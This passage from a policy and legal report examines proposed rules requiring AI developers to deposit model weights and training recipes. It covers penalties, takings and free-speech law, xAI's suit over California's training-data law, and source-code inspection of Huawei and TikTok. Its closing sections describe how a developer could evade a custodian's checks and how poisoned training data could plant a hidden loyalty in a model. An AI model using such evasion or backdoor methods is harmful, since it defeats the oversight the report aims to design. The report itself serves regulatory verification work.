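| Secure AI Act, at least $100,000 a day | $36.5 million | 2.2% | 0.01% |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, at least $1 million a day | $365 million | 22% | 0.1% |
| FRONTIER Act, at most $1 million a day per violation | $365 million | 22% | 0.1% |
| EU AI Act, at most 3% of turnover | $50 million or $10.5 billion | 3% | 3% |

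Biometric Update judged that $1 million a day would hurt even the largest companies and probably stop them from treating fines as a business cost. That seems right for a company near the bottom of the range, but not for Alphabet. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, would be fined at least $2.1 million under the Secure AI Act for releasing a model 21 days early. A 0.2% rise in sales over those three weeks would cover the fine. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, sales would have to rise by just under 2%, which a much better model might also achieve.

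The two Senate bills set minimum penalties, so a court could impose more, but neither bill includes criteria for deciding how much. A penalty based on a percentage of revenue avoids this problem because it grows with the company. For companies with annual revenue above about $12 billion, the EU's maximum penalty exceeds a full year of penalties at the Hawley-Blumenthal minimum.

These bills and laws also include sanctions other than fines. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill bans deployment, the FRONTIER Act lets the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance, and the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93. Losing the European market for a month would probably hurt a frontier developer more than most of these fines.

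### Who else could see the material

The AI Act's approach to release is almost the opposite of a deposit rule's. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, to request only the data they strictly need, and to delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission can have outside experts carry out evaluations and can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements. A custodian bound by Article 78 could not keep a training recipe for five years in case a release trigger occurred.

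The Hawley-Blumenthal bill allows independent third parties to assess models under classified conditions, but it has no rule for passing the material to rivals, researchers or the public. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill does not specify what would then happen to any code and weights the department still held.

The Secure AI Act goes furthest in giving outsiders access to models. The NSA would run a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, and the companies that build their systems could try a frontier model on those systems before its public release. Other federal agencies could pay to use the test-bed. Outside researchers could also use it, but the NSA could restrict what they published to protect proprietary information. These users would get supervised access for a particular purpose, and the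 bill's access provisions set no condition under which the NSA would give anyone the weights. A legislature that wanted conditional release could build on the test-bed, since it already has a custodian, a set of outside users and terms of use.

### Voluntary reviews and hired auditors

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), seeks some of the same access by agreement. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. This limited release comes before the public one.

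The order requires suitable protection of confidentiality and intellectual property, and suitable security against insiders, which is more than either Senate bill provides for developers. It has no penalties, and a developer breaks no rule by being late, sending a different version, keeping its model in-house or disputing the NSA's decision. In practice, the review may be less voluntary than it looks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a new bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

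The administration has taken a similar approach to auditing. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet its auditing commitment by signing a contract with an auditor.

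The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have access to all the staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needs, but the developer could require it to work on the developer's premises and could restrict copying, note-taking and the removal of documents. The bill provides only for inspection and creates no deposit that could be released later.

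The annual audit tests whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer with a vague framework can pass easily. Very large developers face a harder test, because verification organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce must judge at least every six months whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

The developer still chooses and pays its verifier, but the verifier must disclose in its report any important limits on its access. It can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. Deposit custodians could work under the same rule. An escrow agent that might lose its licence over a useless deposit would have a stronger reason than SourceFile had to inspect the contents.

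### Where the bills stand

Congress is unlikely to pass any of these bills this year. Warner introduced the Secure AI Act on 21 July 2026, and King & Spalding thought at the time that it was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. In mid-2026, Legisletter's tracking page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still listed the bill's September 2025 referral to committee as the latest action. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on an AI bill, but they have sponsored several together, so it may not have been this one.

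The FRONTIER Act went to House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending there in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that month that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, but Hashim and colleagues report that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

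Two newer proposals are stricter. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. That would close the gap in Warner's bill without anyone having to hold a copy. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. If the president signed it in June 2027, most would not apply until December 2028.

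## Trade secret and free speech limits on compelled disclosure in the United States

If Congress passed one of these bills, a developer could challenge it in court. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the First Amendment limits its power to make companies speak. No court appears to have applied either amendment to a law requiring developers to deposit model weights or training methods. The closest cases concern pesticides, cigarettes, raisins and summaries of AI training data.

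### Why disclosure destroys a trade secret

Under the definition in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a trade secret is any "formula, pattern, device or compilation of information" that gives a business an advantage over competitors who do not know or use it. The owner must also try to keep it secret. Algorithmic secrets and unpublished model weights easily fit this description.

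A patent holder can publish an invention and still stop others from using it, but a trade secret owner loses the property right by telling anyone who has no duty to keep the secret. The company can still use the information after disclosure, but the Supreme Court considered this irrelevant because the right is valuable only while the owner has exclusive access. Publishing a deposit would therefore destroy the trade secret, but giving it to a custodian that must keep it confidential would not.

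### Pesticide data and the promise of confidentiality

Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Federal law let the EPA use one company's data to evaluate another company's application and disclose much of the data to the public. Monsanto sued, arguing that both practices took its property.

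The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats them as property. Whether the government had taken that property depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. The law had changed twice, so the Court divided the data into three groups by submission date.

| Date of submission | What the law promised | Would use or disclosure be a taking? |
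|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data that qualified as trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new ingredients, and offers of payment from later applicants until year 15, but public disclosure of most safety data at any time | No |

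In the middle period, the government explicitly promised confidentiality, and Monsanto relied on the promise. After 1978, Monsanto knew that the EPA could use and disclose the data, and it submitted the data anyway in exchange for permission to sell its products.

The ruling on the oldest data is harder to defend. The majority held that a company in a heavily regulated industry couldn't count on secrecy without an express promise. Justice O'Connor objected that the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, already forbade officials to disclose such data. It seems odd that a criminal ban would give a company less reason to expect secrecy than a clause in a pesticide law. Still, the lesson for anyone drafting a deposit rule is to put the terms of confidentiality and release in the statute.

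The Court also rejected the argument that the government was taking property for private use by letting rival companies benefit. Congress wanted to avoid duplicate research and increase competition, which the Court considered a sufficient public purpose. A court could not block the law, because Monsanto could sue the United States for compensation afterwards under the Tucker Act.

*Monsanto* offers less support for a rule that would release a training recipe. The 1978 law generally exempted manufacturing and quality control processes from disclosure, unless the EPA found disclosure necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. An equivalent AI rule would publish a developer's safety tests and keep its training methods secret. When the EPA used Monsanto's data to assess a competitor's product, the competitor did not need to see the data.

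The 1972 pesticide disclosure rules let companies mark data as trade secrets but set no standards for doing so. The companies won court rulings that even health and safety data could qualify, which stopped the EPA from disclosing much of the evidence behind its decisions. An AI developer could similarly label its whole deposit a trade secret unless an AI disclosure statute defined what developers could withhold.

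### Cigarette ingredients and raisins

A 1996 Massachusetts law closely resembled a conditional deposit, with the state health department as custodian and the public as beneficiary. Tobacco companies had to give the department a list of each brand's added ingredients, in order of quantity. The department would keep the lists confidential until it had a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that publication "could reduce risks to public health". This finding was the main release trigger, but the state's attorney general also had to advise that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking.

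The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in 2002 in *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*. In the lead opinion, Judge Torruella weighed the companies' expectations, the economic impact and the character of the government's action. Some of the brands were worth billions of dollars. Competitors had tried and failed to copy one another's formulas, and the lists would have made copying much easier. Torruella thought that a state should have to show more than a possible benefit before destroying such valuable secrets. The companies already gave Texas similar lists in confidence, Minnesota required public reports only of certain harmful substances, and nothing in the evidence suggested that Massachusetts needed more.

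Massachusetts replied that the companies knew the terms and could stop selling cigarettes in the state. Torruella answered that Monsanto had received a registration and a period of exclusive use in return for its data, whereas Massachusetts offered only the right to sell a legal product.

*Reilly* is a weaker precedent than the result suggests. The three judges split three ways, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2004) notes. Torruella and the dissenting judge agreed on the three-part test but reached opposite conclusions, and Judge Selya voted with Torruella for different reasons. Courts outside the First Circuit don't have to follow the decision.

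The Supreme Court narrowed *Monsanto* along similar lines in 2015. A federal programme required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, which argued that they had chosen to be in the raisin market. According to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the Court held that the government can't make growers give up their property without compensation as a condition of selling raisins. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* by writing that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack," as quoted in Pacific Legal Foundation's *The right to use your property isn't a privilege the government can*.

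A lawsuit over AI deposits would depend largely on whether the court treated a frontier model like a pesticide, which the government can allow a company to sell in exchange for disclosure, or like raisins, which a producer has an ordinary right to sell. The government would point to models that can help with cyberattacks or weapons. The developer would answer that it needs no federal licence to sell a model and that most people use it for harmless work. A licensing law such as the proposed MONITOR Act would help the government, because it would be granting the licence in return for the deposit. A court might still require the licence to give the developer more than the ordinary right to sell.

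### When the government can make a company speak

Courts are most lenient when the government requires a business to state facts about what it sells. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertising, the Supreme Court allowed such requirements if they cover factual and uncontroversial information and are neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

The Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and it does not cover controversial statements. Other rules on commercial speech usually have to pass the stricter *Central Hudson* test, which requires the government to show that a rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Outside commercial speech, courts generally apply strict scrutiny to compelled statements. The government must then show that the rule is narrowly tailored to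 a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

In November the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, drew a fine distinction between disclosures required by the state's climate laws. It let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court temporarily blocked the duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks. When the court heard the case in January, its judges tested the difference between standardised factual reporting and narratives that require judgement, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026). By analogy, a rule that made developers publish their training compute would probably be safer than one that made them publish an opinion about the chance of catastrophe.

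These tests do not fit a sealed deposit well, because a file that only the custodian can read gives consumers no information. The government would argue that handing over existing files does not count as speech under the First Amendment. Its case would be weaker if engineers had to write new explanations of their methods, which a deposit rule would need to require in order to capture unwritten know-how.

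### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

The only one of these disputes that directly concerns AI, over California's AB 2013, is still in the courts. The law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to train any publicly available generative AI released since January 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve required topics, which include the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified it.

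xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued three days before the law took effect. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers argue that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets are trade secrets. They call publication an automatic taking because it ends xAI's right to exclude others, and say that California would also lose under the three factors used in *Reilly*. xAI began investing in early 2023, a year before the bill's introduction, and the law offers no compensation. The motion also asks for strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and complains that the law never defines "dataset". Consumers judge a model by its performance, in xAI's view, so the main beneficiaries would be its competitors.

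California told the appeals court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming secrecy for material it obtained from other people. That objection misses part of xAI's argument, since a company's choice and mixture of public sources can itself be a secret. The center also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are already working to comply. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a supporting brief in favor of relaxed review for laws that require accurate information about commercial products.

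Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. On free speech, he thought the law might well pass *Zauderer* but considered *Central Hudson* the better test. A consumer might reasonably want to know, for example, whether a developer had trained a model on medical data. Bernal found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under *Central Hudson* but had not shown that it was likely to.

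xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. It put its case to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November. Ten days later the court had still not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Even a win for California would give limited support to a deposit rule, because its law requires so little disclosure. xAI has already complied with a short summary that it says reveals no trade secrets. Popular AI points out that an illustrator could learn a dataset's name from such a summary but might not learn whether the dataset contains a particular drawing. A law that required the full recipe for a model would be harder to satisfy with a vague summary, but it would give the developer a much stronger claim that the government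 had taken its property.

### Four designs compared

Confidential access for a regulator is the safest design because it preserves the trade secret. The government's best evidence is that the tobacco companies obeyed the Texas law and never challenged it. The developer's best argument is that an agency that keeps a copy of its weights has taken its property, as in *Horne*, and exposed it to theft. Inspecting the weights on the developer's own machines would mostly answer this argument. The statute should also expressly promise confidentiality, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not. Under *Monsanto*, a developer that submitted material without such a promise might have no claim if the government later published it, so it would have good reason to sue before handing anything over, as the tobacco companies did.

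Release after a known delay is riskier but defensible. The government would compare it to the pesticide law after 1978, when companies submitted data knowing that their exclusive use would end. The developer would reply that the government can't abolish a property right merely by announcing its plans in advance, and Torruella agreed with that point. The government could strengthen its case by applying the rule only to future models, granting a licence with a period of exclusive use in return, and requiring a specific finding of public need before release. In its motion, xAI itself contrasts AB 2013 with narrower laws that require such findings.

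A rule that gives the deposit to competitors causes the loss that trade secret law exists to prevent. The developer would call it an automatic taking. The government could cite *Monsanto* to argue that helping competitors is a legitimate public purpose, but it would still have to compensate the developer. Its best option would be to make the competitors pay, with an arbitrator setting the price if the companies couldn't agree, as the pesticide law did. It could also require the recipients to keep the material confidential, which would preserve the secret against everyone else, but a rule that published all frontier research would remove that protection too.

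Rules that require release are hardest to defend when they apply to models already built. The developer would argue that it invested when state and federal law protected its secrets and no statute required it to deposit them. The government could rely on the ruling about Monsanto's oldest data, but AI lacks the pesticide industry's long history of regulation. Bernal allowed California to enforce a law that covers older models, though that law requires only summaries. Material developers have given the government under the June 2026 executive order may be especially well protected. The order requires suitable safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property, so a developer could compare its position to Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978.

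### How compensation and delay affect enforcement

A federal deposit rule has an advantage over a state one because, if the only problem is a taking, a developer must normally comply first and then claim compensation under the Tucker Act. That Act does not cover claims against states, and the First Circuit blocked the Massachusetts law outright. Congress could lose this advantage by accident if its statute withdrew the Tucker Act remedy. The Supreme Court found in an earlier ruling in the raisin case that the farm statute had done so, which let the growers raise the taking as a defence against a fine, according to Justia's *Agriculture Law Opinion Summaries*. The later decision confirmed that they did not have to pay the fine first, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Horne v. Department of Agriculture*.

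The compensation could be large enough to deter a government from using its own rule. The case summary *Takings Clause* explains that *Horne* requires payment of fair market value at the time of the taking, with no deduction for the supposed benefits of regulation. Suppose a leading developer can train a model for $500 million and a competitor's methods are one year behind. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress, the same model would cost the competitor six times as much, or $3 billion, so the competitor might pay up to $2.5 billion for the secret. If an official saw a 40% chance of owing that amount, the expected cost would be $1 billion, and the official might never order the release.

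A two-year delay would change the calculation, because the competitor's own methods would probably have overtaken the old recipe by then. The two sides would still disagree about when the court should value the recipe, with the developer arguing for the day of deposit and the government for the day of release.

Free speech claims are more useful to a developer that wants to delay disclosure, because compensation does not cure a First Amendment violation and a court can suspend the law. Business groups sued over California's climate laws in January 2024, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and parts of those laws are still on hold almost three years later. The tobacco companies sued in 1996, won a preliminary injunction in 1997 and got their final ruling in 2002. At Epoch AI's rate, a three-year-old training recipe needs 216 times as much compute as a current one, and a six-year-old recipe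 needs about 47,000 times as much. A developer that wins an early injunction therefore protects its algorithmic secrets for as long as they matter, even if it later loses.

Without an injunction, a developer that refused to comply for three years and then lost in court would owe about $1.1 billion at the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's minimum penalty of $1 million a day. Many companies would presumably comply under protest.

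A statute could reduce the effect of litigation by treating deposit and release as separate duties. The developer would have to deposit the material immediately, under a firm promise of confidentiality, and a lawsuit could suspend only the release. Massachusetts tried something similar, with regulations that let a manufacturer stop publication by suing. But the state reserved the right to publish the lists later, and the court also suspended the duty to report them. An AI statute would therefore need to provide that the confidential deposit continues even if a court strikes down the release.

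## Source code inspection at Huawei and TikTok

A confidential deposit is useful only if it matches the system the developer runs. Britain and the United States faced this problem with two companies they distrusted: Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and TikTok, a video app whose parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. Both companies opened their source code to an inspector to stay in the market, although no statute specifically required it. Neither arrangement appears to have included a condition that would trigger the code's release, so the two cases mainly provide evidence about inspection.

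### Huawei's inspectors in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Its staff searched the code of Huawei equipment for weaknesses and reported them to network operators and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Huawei owned the centre and employed the staff.

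Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”* reports that a parliamentary committee objected in 2013 to the "self-policing arrangement" at Huawei's Cyber Security Evaluation Centre and wanted GCHQ employees to do the work. The National Security Adviser's review, the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), rejected this proposal. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers whose code was in its products, which would have complicated access for anyone outside the company. The review also cited the risk that taxpayers could become liable for commercial losses if GCHQ stood between Huawei and its customers. It recommended that GCHQ lead the selection of the centre's senior staff and chair a new oversight board.

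The board began work in 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and the other members came from government departments, network operators, Huawei and the centre itself. It tried to work by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision. Every inspector needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, which made recruitment difficult. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant product at least every two years.

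### How build equivalence works

The inspectors could read Huawei's source code, but British networks ran binaries, the runnable programs that Huawei compiled in China from source code. Build equivalence is a way of showing that a binary came from a particular set of source code.

Suppose Huawei supplies the source code for a router. It must also supply a full record of the build environment, including the compiler version, the supporting code libraries and every setting. The inspectors recreate that environment on a clean machine and compile the source into their own binary. They then copy the binary from a router in a live network and run both files through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing even one character in a file gives a completely different fingerprint, so if the two fingerprints match, the source code the inspectors read can produce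 exactly the software in the router.

This works only with what Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues call "reproducible builds", where the same source and build environment always give the same output. Many programs don't build this way. For example, some compilers write the current time into the program, so compiling the same code a minute later changes the fingerprint. *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems* (Shi, Wen and colleagues, 2021) traces the differences to the build environment, the compiler and related tools, or the software itself.

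The British inspectors therefore accepted binaries that were equivalent but not identical, as long as someone could explain the differences. This looser standard is more practical, but it relies on judgement, because a few unexplained bytes could be a harmless timestamp or part of a back door.

### What the annual reports found

The early reports were favourable. In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied with the centre's assurance about risks to national security. From 2018 the board gave only "limited assurance", partly because nobody could match the source code to the products.

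Huawei chose four products to test build equivalence. By the end of 2018 it had managed a repeatable build for one, a broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions their networks didn't have. The centre had not finished validating the other three. When the inspectors looked for the cause, they found build machines that still contained leftovers from earlier builds, compilers that gave different results each time, and components with the same version number but significantly different contents. The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded it could not be confident that the inspected code was the code running in British networks.

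The inspectors still found many defects in the code. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six full copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. In places, Huawei's programmers had redefined a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

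Under a deposit rule, a developer could fail a correspondence check without trying to cheat. Huawei delivered its source code, but its build process was so disorderly that the delivery proved little. A dishonest company could create the same disorder deliberately, and an inspector would struggle to tell the difference.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* records that eight Huawei product builds met the NCSC's standard during 2020, ten years after the centre opened, and that Huawei had promised equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from that December. The board still saw no overall improvement in software quality. The government had already decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from British 5G networks by 2027, after new American sanctions made the NCSC doubt that it could provide enough assurance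 about some future products. The government has since ended the oversight committee's work, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

### Oracle and TikTok's source code

American officials feared that China could use TikTok to collect data on Americans or to influence what they watched. In August 2022 TikTok made its final offer of a security agreement, part of a plan known as Project Texas. A separate American subsidiary would run the service, and the software company Oracle would store its data and inspect its source code, including the algorithm that recommends videos to each user. Oracle would have 180 days for its first review. If TikTok deployed unreviewed code, the American government could temporarily shut the service down.

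Under Project Texas, Oracle would compile the app from the code it had reviewed and send it to the app stores itself, according to Platformer's *A visit to TikTok's transparency center*. This avoided the need for build equivalence in the app. On the servers, only code that had passed inspection would run. TikTok started some of this voluntarily. It says Oracle's review began in August 2022 and an inspection centre in Maryland opened in January 2023. That May, BNN Bloomberg reported that Oracle had started inspecting "portions" of the code there.

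The government rejected the offer, and in 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to app stores and hosting in the United States. The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the law and explained why officials doubted that code review would be enough. ByteDance would still write the code, and the government lacked the visibility and resources to monitor compliance. Even if Oracle could verify every line, officials thought China could exert influence through commercial features of the platform that a code review wouldn't identify.

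The court treated whether Oracle could inspect TikTok's code adequately as a national security judgement and deferred to the government instead of deciding the question itself. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that inspection fails, but better evidence that a government may refuse to rely on inspection when it distrusts the company that keeps writing the code.

### What the 2026 joint venture changed

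In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the protection of American users' data and the recommendation algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15%, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% stake that would by itself make the venture foreign-controlled under the 2024 law. An Oracle executive sits on the seven-member board.

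Oracle's role in the review also became less clear. Under Project Texas, Oracle was the "trusted third party" that would inspect the code. Now the joint venture reviews the code, "assisted by" Oracle. The venture promises to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank critical of the deal, notes that TikTok had already introduced such retraining and that ByteDance keeps control of the source code.

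TikTok is a closer precedent for AI than Huawei because its arrangement includes retraining. A recommendation algorithm learns from data, so its source code shows how it learns but not everything it has learned. An inspector could approve every line of code and still miss a preference that came from the training data. Retraining on fresh data might remove that preference, but only if the venture retrains the component that contains it.

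Outsiders can confirm the venture's owners and board members, but very little about the inspection. ComplexDiscovery, a trade site, writes that inspectors had access to check whether the reviewed code matched the deployed code, but having access does not show that it matched. The 2024 law does not require publication of the deal's terms, according to PolitiFact. In a letter to Oracle in May, Senator Markey (2026) asked whether its employees would review any code, whether anyone had finished reviewing the code ByteDance originally licensed to the venture, and which models the venture would retrain. Markey wrote that Oracle had refused repeated requests for a briefing.

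In August the government nevertheless lifted its ban on TikTok on federal devices, after the Justice Department concluded that the app was no longer a security threat. China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026) attributes the decision to the change of ownership and mentions no findings from a code review.

### Why a model is harder to check than a router

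Retraining an AI model is the equivalent of rebuilding the binary. Even if a custodian had the 2.9 million chip-days in the earlier example, the new weights would almost certainly have a different fingerprint from the originals.

The reason is rounding. Computer chips keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the answer. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order on each run, and every training step builds on the rounding errors of the previous one. Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training, and they would have to plan for it beforehand.

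A custodian can check that it holds the right weights without retraining anything, by comparing a fingerprint of the deposited file with one of the file on the developer's servers. The custodian must choose the servers and take the fingerprint there itself, because a developer could otherwise show it one machine that holds the deposited file while the others run a different one. Developers often serve a compressed copy of a model, with each weight rounded to fewer digits to save memory. The copy behaves almost the same but has a different fingerprint, so the custodian would need to compress the deposited file in the same way before comparing the two.

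A matching fingerprint also doesn't verify the filters or the system prompt (the developer's written instructions to the model), which affect the answers too. Routing software may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, so a developer could deposit the correct weights for a model that answers only 5% of users' questions. The deposit would have to include the prompts, filters and routing rules, and the custodian would need the live system's records showing which model answered each request.

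All of these can change quickly. Oracle's 180-day review would be too slow for a developer that releases a new model every few months, and a developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. The custodian could copy Project Texas and install every approved model and prompt on the servers itself, which would prevent most mismatches. But this would delay urgent repairs, such as a new filter against dangerous misuse. If the rule let urgent repairs skip review, developers could use the exception for other changes. Markey raised the same worry about TikTok, that someone might hide malicious code in an urgent security patch.

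### Checking how a developer trained a model

Matching the weights does not show that the deposited training recipe produced them. The easiest evidence to obtain is the training log, which records the data used at each step, the model's error rate and the chips it ran on. The custodian could compare the log with the datacentre's electricity use and chip records to see whether the totals are plausible. This comparison would probably expose a completely made-up training run. It would miss a small change to the data or a short extra round of training that the developer left out of the log. It also wouldn't explain why the developer chose the training settings.

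A stronger check is to rerun part of the training. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and gives the custodian each copy's fingerprint as training proceeds, so the developer can't invent copies later. The custodian then picks some intervals at random, repeats the recorded steps from the saved weights and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. The custodian has to allow for rounding differences, and a developer might hide a small change within that allowance.

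The computing required depends on how much cheating the custodian wants to catch. Suppose the developer divides a run of 2.9 million chip-days into 1,000 intervals and falsifies ten of them. Rerunning ten random intervals would take 29,000 chip-days and have only about a 10% chance of including a false one. A 95% chance would require rerunning about 260 intervals, or roughly 750,000 chip-days. Sampling is therefore good at catching a developer that deposited the wrong recipe altogether but poor at catching one that altered a few steps.

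Even a perfect rerun would only confirm that the recorded data produced the weights. If the data contained examples designed to create a hidden loyalty, the rerun would reproduce the loyalty and the model would pass the check. The custodian would still need people to read samples of the data. It would also need access to the weights, unless zero-knowledge proofs (cryptographic proofs of a claim about hidden data that reveal nothing else about the data) become practical at this scale. The HCSEC Oversight Board similarly said that linking Huawei's source code to a binary gave no assurance that either was secure.

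### When the inspected company pays the inspector

Both inspectors had financial ties to the company whose code they examined, but the surrounding controls were very different.

| | Huawei's centre | Oracle under the 2026 venture |
|---|---|---|
| Financial tie | Huawei owned it and agreed its budget | Owns 15% of the venture and hosts its data |
| Who chose the senior staff | GCHQ led the selection | Oracle chooses its own |
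| Who decided what to inspect | The NCSC | Not public |
| Published findings | A detailed report every year | Very few details by May 2026 |

Huawei's inspectors reported damaging findings about their own employer for years, which is strong evidence that an inspector on the company's payroll can be honest. GCHQ controlled their security clearances and senior appointments, and the government paid Ernst & Young to audit the inspection centre's independence each year. Oracle has a weaker reason to report problems, because a scandal at TikTok would reduce the value of its shares and threaten a large customer.

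The British controls still had gaps. The centre's managing director needed a letter from Huawei to control its budget and hire staff, and the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the letter lapsed in December 2020 before Huawei renewed it. Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the inspectors requested that year, a problem auditors had raised before. The board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to inspect. None of this seems to have done much harm, but a company that wanted to obstruct its inspectors could do so in any of these ways.

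An AI custodian would be under more pressure, since many of the people who can understand frontier training code work for frontier developers or might want to. A statute could require developers to pay a fee to a regulator, which would use it to pay the custodian, and ban the custodian from owning shares in the companies it inspects. It could also bar inspectors from taking jobs with those companies for a year or two, though this would make recruitment even harder than it was in Banbury.

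An independent inspector also needs someone to act on its findings. The NCSC's predecessor first told Huawei to keep proper track of its code and build tools in 2010. In 2016, Huawei rejected a report from its own centre describing many of the faults the board later confirmed. The board could publish criticism and lower its level of assurance, but it had no power to fine Huawei or stop its sales. A custodian for AI deposits would need a regulator that could suspend a model after a failed correspondence check, with a deadline much shorter than the eight years it took for Huawei's problems to appear in the 2019 report.

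## Release after a fixed time: Qt and Grok

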